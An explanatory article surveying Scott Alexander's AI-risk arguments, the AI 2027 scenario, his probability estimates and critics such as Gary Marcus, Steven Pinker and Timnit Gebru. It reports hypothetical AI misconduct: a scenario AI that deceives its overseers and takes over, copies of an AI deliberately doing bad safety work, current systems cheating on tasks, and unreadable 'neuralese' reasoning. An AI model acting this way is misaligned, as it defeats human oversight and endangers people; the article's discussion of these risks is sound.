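# Criticisms of Scott Alexander's AI risk writing and his replies

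## What has Scott Alexander argued about AI risk, and who disputes it?

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. His subjects include medicine, statistics, politics and the possibility that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. He is not a machine-learning researcher, but he has many readers in the technology industry and in the rationalist community, a network of people interested in better reasoning and AI risk, centered on the forum LessWrong and blogs like his. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay against one of Alexander's positions, that he has ranked Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens.

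Several terms recur in the arguments about Alexander's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people can do, though definitions vary and Alexander has his own. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Alexander's estimates put the danger from AI within about twenty years, so someone who isn't a longtermist could share his worry.

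The debate also involves two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. People in AI ethics study harms that AI systems do now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label training data, and ask who benefits and who is harmed. People in AI safety try to keep increasingly capable systems from causing disasters, through misuse or because the systems escape human control. Much of their work is on alignment, the attempt to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The fields overlap in subject matter but developed with different founders, funders and vocabularies, and some of the bitterest criticism of Alexander comes from people in AI ethics.

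### The case in steps

Alexander outlined his argument in a 2015 essay, *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*. He argued that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually build AI as capable as themselves, and that progress will continue beyond that point. Once AI far surpasses humans, he wrote, our survival will depend on whether its goals agree with ours. He concluded that since useful research on that problem is already possible, it should begin before the need is obvious. He develops the individual steps in other essays and updates them in recent posts.

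Alexander argues in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 11, 2026) that AI may come to surpass people. He says it is in one sense already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but it gets confused, lacks initiative, has poor awareness of its situation and makes things up. He thinks those faults are shrinking, and relies on measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of tasks AI can complete. He then expects AI to go from expert level to beyond the top geniuses in less time than it took to reach expert level, as happened in chess and Go.

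The speed of the later stages depends on whether AI can speed up AI research. Sceptics object that research needs experiments and experiments need computing power, so a shortage of chips would hold back even a large number of clever AI researchers. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (April 2025) that about half of AI progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, and that intelligence can get more out of a fixed supply of chips through many small improvements that compound. He listed such improvements and cited a survey in which he and his co-authors asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power. Most answered "somewhat faster". This is weak support for the takeoff of about a year that he inferred from it.

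The second step concerns the AI's goals. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) used the example of an instruction to cure cancer, which a machine could satisfy by killing everyone who might get it. In the 2026 version, he argues more abstractly that value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an AI will probably end up with a different one. This counting argument proves little by itself, because training does not pick values at random. Alexander recognizes this, and *My AI Opinions* lists the evidence on the other side. Language models have turned out surprisingly friendly. They seem to understand human values well, and developers can use one model's judgement of what is good to train another. Research on "emergent misalignment" also suggests that good and evil are such prominent directions inside a model that pushing it along one of them changes much else too.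 But he also notes that many current systems already cheat on their tasks.

Alexander's argument about competition draws on *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), his essay on situations in which anyone who refuses to sacrifice some value loses to those who will. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he applied the idea to states. If superintelligence gives a country the kind of advantage a nuclear monopoly would, the country about to get it first has reason to use it at once, and the country about to come second has reason to do something desperate first, perhaps strike data centres. Companies face a milder version of this pressure. An AI that reasons in raw numerical states, which the essay calls "neuralese", may be quicker than one that reasons in English, but nobody can read its thoughts, and a company that gives up the speed for oversight falls behind.

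Alexander's case for starting safety work early has changed since 2015, when he had to argue that anything useful could be done at all. By 2025 he expected a takeoff too fast for legislation or mass campaigns, and he expected the outcome to depend on a few people inside the companies. He now estimates that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points lower with a strong alignment team that had years and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre, rushed one.

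### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The best-known version of the case is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project after breaking with the company in 2024, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander rewrote the team's material in an engaging style. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to help with AI research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 triples the normal pace, and with Agent-3 the company reaches ten times the normal pace by mid-2027. Agent-4, a superhuman researcher, has its own goals and is deceiving its overseers. When this leaks, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to continue. In the "race"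 ending they continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims, and a few years later the machines kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company cuts the channels through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and trains more transparent successors, and humanity survives.

The *AI 2027* team called 2027 the single most likely year but said their medians were somewhat later. Alexander said he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the story, and in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he admitted doubting that the economy would convert to robots in one year, as it does in the scenario.

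Since then the authors have moved their dates later and then earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would lay off all its software engineers to keep, was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also recorded clear misses. For example, China had not, as far as they could tell,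 merged its AI projects into a national effort.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the extra speed due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI's contribution to the pace was five months ahead of the scenario. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team. This is a later milestone than the automated coder. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

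METR's figure is much better evidence for the loop than the survey Alexander had used earlier, though it does not show that the loop will continue through a shortage of chips. Its error range is also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasters wrote quickly, and their own model, even with its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. A surprise of that size is a reason both to move forecasts earlier and to trust the model less.

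### Alexander's own numbers

Alexander's estimates are more cautious than his co-authors', and he published them five months before that update. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, whether or not employers have let it do them. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause. He estimates the later stages separately.

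| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century's technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
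| humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander points out that the first two rows imply that, in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading through offices. A slow effect on employment is therefore weak evidence against his forecasts. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the last row's point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

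Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Much of the difference comes from his hope that millions of copies of an AI no smarter than top human researchers will solve alignment before more dangerous AI exists. He grants that this might fail if the copies deliberately do bad work.

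People usually quote the 20% as Alexander's "p(doom)", as he does himself, but it is narrower than what philosophers call existential risk. He adds a 30% chance that, if the first such AIs spare humanity, they will still permanently curtail its potential, whether through half-learned values, service to an abhorrent regime or a war on the way. If the 30% applies to the surviving 80% of cases, the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. None of these numbers comes from a model. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, and he says he does not understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws.

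### What he wants done

Alexander wants the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. Each would monitor the other's data centres for illegal training, and both would train slowly enough for researchers to test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less keen on a total stop, because algorithms would keep improving until small groups outside both countries' control could race ahead. He puts the chance of a well-designed agreement before the point of no return at about 40%. He favours a pause even though he guesses that, during a thirty-year one, bioweapons, nuclear war and social decay would each have a 5% chance of destroying civilisation. His co-author Larsen made a similar proposal in a July report, which called for a "verified slowdown" stretching development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

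He is much less supportive of safety-minded people stopping on their own. In 2025 he opposed campaigns to make them quit AI companies, and in autumn 2026 he wrote *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which started a dispute among people who share his fears. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, but holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, one company halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no rival follows. Vitalik Buterin objects to a fallback that Alexander wants to keep open, in which the more careful companies build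 dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this the same in practice as the openly nationalist plan. The comparison is hostile, but it points to a real tension, because Alexander's 2014 essay on competition described this kind of reasoning as the trap.

### The critics, and three kinds of objection

Critics outside that circle reject more than his tactics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, says that Alexander overrates what current AI can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that AI may not be so dangerous. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in autumn 2026, and Pinker declined, giving his reasons in an open letter. Alexander then called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist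 who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, also trace the movements behind such talk to eugenics. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and several journalists treat the fear as a product of Silicon Valley's own habits of mind.

The critics raise three kinds of objection. Marcus and Pinker say that Alexander's claims about AI are false or badly overstated. Gebru's complaint about distraction is that his priorities are wrong. The eugenics thesis and the Silicon Valley thesis hold that the origins of his beliefs should make us suspicious of them. Gebru raises more than one kind of objection.

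Answering one kind of objection mostly leaves the others unanswered. If AI passed every test that Marcus ever set, Alexander's forecasts would look better, but someone who thinks that regulators should deal first with police misusing face recognition would still have no reason to wait. Persuading that person requires an argument about how much attention is available and whether concern for one danger really reduces concern for the other. Even if Alexander showed that it does not, his forecasts could still be wrong. His priorities do depend partly on his forecasts, since they would be hard to defend if the chance of catastrophe were close to zero. However, a high chance would not by itself show that any particular safety project deserves funding.

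Criticisms based on the origins of AI risk beliefs are trickier to assess. A belief with disreputable origins can be true, and proving every link back to the eugenicists would not change the probability of misaligned AI if the arguments for it stood on their own. But Alexander's arguments rely partly on other people's judgement. He takes his dates largely from a small group of forecasters, and on alignment he gives about equal weight to most of the specialists on one side and most ordinary people and ordinary AI experts on the other. It is fair to ask how these people formed their views, who pays them and whom they listen to, though those questions are irrelevant where he gives a mechanism or a measurement.

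## Is Gary Marcus right that Alexander overrates current AI?

Marcus's objection is easier to check than the others, because he and Alexander made predictions that can be compared with later AI systems. Their quarrel started with GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Marcus, often working with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, collected prompts that the models completed absurdly. Given a prompt about adding a trophy to a table that already held two, GPT-2 put the total at five. Given a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a cranberry drink, GPT-3 continued it with "You are now dead." Marcus concluded that such systems learn which words go together without forming any model of the world.

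### The exchange of June 2022

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander reported trying the same sentences on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and four and a half out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected Marcus to keep finding silly mistakes, bigger models to stop making them, and critics to then find slightly less silly ones. He added that none of this showed Marcus was wrong, since programmers could have patched the worst faults of ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without bringing it close to human intelligence.

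In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the systems had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no sign that they now understood the world. He also passed on a good point from Davis, who noted that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model failed and so couldn't have noticed any that the newer one had started to fail. Since these models answer partly at random, retesting only the failures would show some improvement even if the newer model were no better. When Davis ran the full set, he found a smaller gain and some new failures.

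Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disputed what Marcus inferred from such failures. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander defended the scaling hypothesis, the claim that models of the current kind keep gaining abilities as size, data and computing power grow, perhaps up to human level. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander used 100 trillion for the human brain, which he called the "irresponsible" answer. On that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. He didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized network would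 fail.

Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He wrote that she wasn't missing a part of her brain and was doing what adults do, only worse. He suspected that people don't start out with a model of the world either, but predict patterns, then patterns in those patterns, until at some depth the result begins to look like logic. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether this was true.

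One child's answers to a short quiz are weak evidence of how GPT-3 compared with children, but one child is enough for the argument. If she has some model of the world and still fails more than a quarter of the questions, then failing them doesn't show the lack of a world model. Her result doesn't show that GPT-3 had one either, since her mistakes and GPT-3's could have different causes.

### What the two men's numbers say

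In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus complained that Alexander had described him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he had only called them evidence and a reason to look seriously at alternatives. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 228* that he had used "prove" colloquially, and he changed the word.

Marcus also answered two of Alexander's forecasts with forecasts of his own. One was about neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

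| Claim about the first AGI | Alexander | Marcus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will need no further paradigm shift | 40% | about 10% |
| It will work without added symbolic machinery | 66% | 20% |

The first row shows that Alexander also thought a further shift more likely than not. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend from deep learning, and each figure in the table is the chance that this and something else are both true. Marcus read the 66% as leaving a 34% chance for symbols, but 10 points of that belong to futures in which AGI has no important ancestor in deep learning. That leaves 24% for a deep-learning system with symbols deliberately added. The two men's real disagreement was about symbols, since 24% is still far below Marcus's 80%.

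They also defined a paradigm shift differently. Alexander's 40% estimate covered AGI that differed from the AI of 2022 up to about as much as that AI differed from the AI of 2015. That allows for a large change, because the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, dates from 2017. Marcus would have counted a much smaller change as a shift, such as the field making language models one component of a larger system, for instance one with a memory for symbolic statements, instead of simply enlarging them.

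Marcus accepted both bets. Alexander noted that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days and said he would stop the exchange. The two never seem to have finalized the bets by agreeing on a stake, a judge or a definition of AGI.

### The image bet

Alexander did make a proper bet with one of his commenters, Vitor, about compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and their relations. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, was bad at this. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix the problem within months. Vitor thought a real solution would require something close to human-level AI.

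They agreed on five prompts: the astronaut; a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth; a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail; and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. A model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 1, 2025, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts.

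Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Google's Imagen three out of five. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether the object on the llama was a bell, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer.

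Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, criticized Alexander for trying several models on five questions, allowing ten attempts at each and then celebrating the best result. Winoground was already available as a proper test, with 1,600 items that depend on word order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90% on it, while the models its makers tested did little better than chance. Marcus was right about the statistics. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won, but he denied that Google had misled him and still thought the pictures were "some evidence" for scaling.

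The later rounds took longer than he had expected, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

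The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, ruled that Alexander had clearly won. The terms were easy, since three good pictures out of fifty would have been enough, but ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Alexander took the result as support for his view that "real understanding" is pattern-matching at sufficient depth. He also reported that 4o couldn't quite draw a more complicated
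scene, which called for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet but argued that this modest result did not show, as Alexander claimed, that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures made to match them could have been in the training data. Marcus then asked 4o for a row of five figures on a stage: a person missing an arm, a dog with an extra leg, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. 4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such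 failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered a new bet.

In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander said that his post had already addressed all of this except contamination, and that 4o could clearly handle other prompts about as difficult. He also apologised to Vitor, who had conceded the bet but objected to Alexander's conduct. Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and made it again without consulting Vitor.

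Fresh prompts of equal difficulty are the right test, because 4o should have done much worse on them if it had merely learned the five famous scenes. One reader on Astral Codex Ten asked for new versions of pictures that Marcus had complained about in 2022, including a horse riding a cowboy, and got good results. But readers also found simple requests that failed. Even when they insisted, they couldn't get a clock to show any time except about ten past ten, which is how clocks usually appear in pictures. So 4o had learned something general about relations between objects, but it still sometimes reverted to common images. Marcus's stage scene was both crowded and bizarre, so it is hard to say which caused the model to fail. "Mastered" was too strong a word in 2025, but the result also fits poorly with the idea that such systems only memorise.

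### Marcus on *AI 2027*

Marcus had already criticized Alexander's larger forecast before that dispute. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), he called it effective fiction written to look like science and found no causal mechanism in it. Each AI, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, is much better than the one before, and the jumps come from things like "neuralese recurrence," with no explanation of how anyone would make them work. The scenario also relies partly on synthetic data, which is training material that AI produces for itself. Marcus agreed that this had helped in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but nobody can check an answer about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones.

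Marcus's best point is the one about synthetic data, since it gives a reason why progress might stay confined to some fields. He asks for too much when he demands a mechanism. Someone in 1990 could have forecast that computer chips would keep getting faster without being able to design the chips of 2010. Such a forecast depends on whether the trend continues, and Marcus also attacked the trend. He called METR's graph of task lengths flawed and said the scenario assumes every exponential will continue indefinitely.

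Marcus's best-known argument against the scenario is a piece of arithmetic. He supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a "generous" 5% and, for simplicity, treated them as independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion.

The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. With eight steps at 80% each, the product is about 17%, and at 90% each it is about 43%. Marcus never lists the eight steps or argues for the probability of each.

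Whether the eight steps are independent matters as much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is good at speeding up AI research, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case each has a 5% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the eight chances gives 0.4%. But the chance of all eight happening is about 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The steps in *AI 2027* are linked in this way, since each AI helps to build the next.

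Marcus also says in one passage that a missed step would delay the timeline, perhaps by years or decades, but his multiplication assumes it would make the catastrophe impossible. If a missed step only causes a delay, the tiny number he gets is just the chance of this exact story happening on this exact schedule. The authors never expressed much confidence in that schedule, and Alexander himself gave it about a 20% chance.

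Alexander and his co-authors seem not to have answered Marcus point by point. The *AI 2027* team's round-up of reactions addressed other complaints, such as that the scenario underrates China and the public's anger at AI hackers. Marcus says that he read a small piece of the scenario in draft, but a commenter on the pseudonymous titotal's critique of its timeline model wrote that the team had sent Marcus all of it, including the background forecasts. Marcus did discuss the published forecast of superhuman coding, and called it thoughtful. He noted that it showed such coding could come in 2027, which is much less than the main story needs.

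Marcus thought it unlikely that agents would really advance AI research by the end of 2025, and expected them to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. The team's own grading put 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which supports his doubts about the schedule. But METR's autumn 2026 estimate for Anthropic implies that agents were speeding up research within about a year and a half of his article, so he was wrong that they would spend years being debugged. His claim that general intelligence is years or decades further off than the scenario says is still open.

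Marcus's last charge is that the scenario, a vivid account by an outside group, is free marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which want investors to believe that AGI is near. He also thought its emphasis on conflict with China would encourage hawks in both countries to spend more on the race. Still, he shares part of the worry. He praised the aim of getting people to act, and in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The effect he describes is plausible, but he names no investor or official whom the scenario moved, and Alexander does not seem to have answered the charge. Even if Marcus is right, his charge concerns whether publishing was wise rather than whether the forecast is accurate.

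### The evidence up to late 2026

In July 2025 Marcus correctly said that AI still did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Chollet and colleagues, who made the puzzles, recorded a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This closely fits Alexander's rule of thumb from 2022 that an embarrassing failure lasts a year or two.

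On ordinary work, however, recent models fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

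This supports Marcus's long-standing view that test scores overstate AI's abilities. It damages Alexander's position less than it may seem to, because he admitted much the same faults in a list of his opinions on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. The faults have also changed. In 2020 Marcus showed that a model couldn't count trophies or remember that clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and he attributed this to the lack of a model of the world. A system that reports the wrong findings from a research project has a problem with judgement, which may or may not have the same cause.

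Marcus predicts that compositional failures obvious to a teenager will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In a set of five-year forecasts from 2023, which the archive page *Gary Marcus* reprints, Alexander gave a 30% chance that Marcus would still be able to find three fairly normal situations in which the best language models usually make ridiculous errors that a teenager wouldn't.

The same page reprints a complaint about Marcus's other bets. Marcus had bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would do things like write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery by 2027. Alexander thought these terms were far too generous to someone whose public statements sound as if AI does nothing like thinking. The complaint is fair, because Marcus could win that bet even if most of what he said about AI in 2020 had stopped being true. But Alexander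 also conceded that the public judges predictions unfairly. If only one of fifty predicted breakthroughs arrived, he wrote, people would remember that one and laugh at Marcus.

### Is a reasoning model just more scaling?

Much of the progress since 2024 came from a change in training. Developers have a model write out its working before it answers and use reinforcement learning to reward working that leads to correct answers. The model also gets more computing time for each question. Who was right in 2022 depends on whether this counts as scaling, and each side can argue that the progress supports its view.

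Marcus predicted then that a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger, with "no extra bells and whistles", could not follow novels and films with real comprehension. He promised a video admitting his error if it did. Reasoning models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. A comment under Alexander's 2025 post, evidently by Marcus, says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. The success of reinforcement learning fits that claim well. According to Mind Matters' *Flash!: Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds*, Marcus has since written that his view of scaling "has gone mainstream".

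The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argues that reasoning models are still language models with a lot of added reinforcement learning, and that scaling clearly still brings improvements. By the standard Alexander used in 2022, this is right, because the change from earlier language models to reasoning models is smaller than the change from the networks of 2015 to GPT-3. Reasoning models also differ greatly from the neurosymbolic designs Marcus recommended, since they work through problems in ordinary text and nobody built rules of logic into them. Marcus was right that size alone would not be enough, but the missing piece was easier to find than he had suggested and was mostly not the one he had proposed.

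In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argues that needing another invention as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old, wouldn't delay AGI much. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *t* years has even odds of lasting *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within *t*/3 years. That is three years for an invention as big as the transformer and a little over five for one as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new design quickly, so little time would pass between the invention and its full use.

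This is a good answer to anyone who moves from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is far away". But it is a very rough estimate, because it uses a single waiting time, assumes that one invention will be enough, and doesn't depend on which ability is missing. Several readers on Astral Codex Ten had in mind the ability to keep learning from work, as an employee does, which models lack because developers freeze their parameters before release. Some thought companies could add this ability once it became worthwhile. Others thought a system that starts by imitating text can never acquire it. If they are right, we can infer very little from the transformer's age about how long the wait will be.

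## Are the AI ethics critics right about distraction and ideology?

Critics from AI ethics object mainly to the priorities and ideology behind fears like Alexander's, but one of their objections, like Marcus's, is about what AI can do. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and critics have since used the phrase "stochastic parrots" to dismiss talk of AGI as hype.

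### Stochastic parrots

Bender and her co-authors started from the idea that language joins form to meaning, which is what a speaker wants a listener to grasp. Developers train a language model on form alone, by having it predict words in a huge quantity of text, so it can learn only which forms tend to go together. It strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text that somebody meant. On this view, fluent output is not evidence of progress toward a machine that understands.

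That was one part of a longer case against ever-larger models. The paper also objected to the energy used in training, because the environmental harm falls hardest on the people who benefit least from the models. It argued that text from the internet carries the prejudices of the people who write most of it, and that developers were using too much of it for anyone to check. It recommended that they choose and document their data with care instead of taking everything they could get.

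Alexander replied to the charge about meaning in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that chatbots do more than predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), because companies also train them on human feedback. Her commenters answered that this training only adds layers to a prediction machine. Alexander thinks Piper's description is good but answers the commenters differently, arguing that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does inside. He compares people and models level by level.

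| Level | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sense impression | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning produces | A model of the world, and ordinary thinking | Probably also a model of the world |
| The machinery underneath | Doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Spirals in a six-dimensional space |

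Alexander argues that training a model on prediction doesn't mean it answers a maths question by recalling which syllables usually follow "three". He compares this to evolution, which shaped the brain for reproduction. People still don't think about reproduction when they do sums, and a monk can use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy. Learning to predict well also involves gaining knowledge, since someone who meets a tiger can best predict what happens next by knowing that tigers pounce.

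The spirals in the last row come from an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model must track how far along the line it is. A separate internal feature for each position would take about 100 dimensions, and a single feature that increased with position would be too coarse. Training produced a compromise, a curve wound through six dimensions, which the model rotates to compare its position with the length of the line.

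This refutes the inference that a model trained to predict words contains nothing but word statistics. But the 2021 argument also assumes that text alone gives no access to what the text is about. The length of a line is a fact about text, so a model could represent it perfectly without understanding anything about tigers. Alexander's human learner predicts actual tigers, while the model predicts sentences about them. He mentions this difference between tokens and sense impressions as one of several arguments he has left for a planned FAQ, and it is the one he most needs to answer. The image bet is better evidence on this point, because a program that puts the lipstick on the fox has connected words to something other than words. But the program also learned from pictures, so it doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

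The claim that these systems don't mean anything by what they write also does little to show that AGI is hype. A system that did nearly all knowledge work without understanding a word would still meet Alexander's definition of AGI, and most of the dangers he describes would remain.

His reply doesn't address the paper's points about energy and biased data, and he doesn't claim that it does. If anything, those points are stronger if he is right about the models, because companies will build more of a technology that works and use it for more decisions about people.

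### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between the two research fields, describes the distraction charge as ethicists make it. They hold that a focus on extinction reflects a lack of care for harms that fall mainly on minorities, and that extinction grips elites because AI is unlikely to hurt them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Some people who worry about extinction have invited this complaint. When asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Gebru and Torres quote him in their 2024 paper, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

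Alexander's main exchange on the subject was with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who told readers in a 2021 *Washington Post* op-ed to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". Acemoglu cited lost jobs, damage to democracy and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, and concluded that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence.

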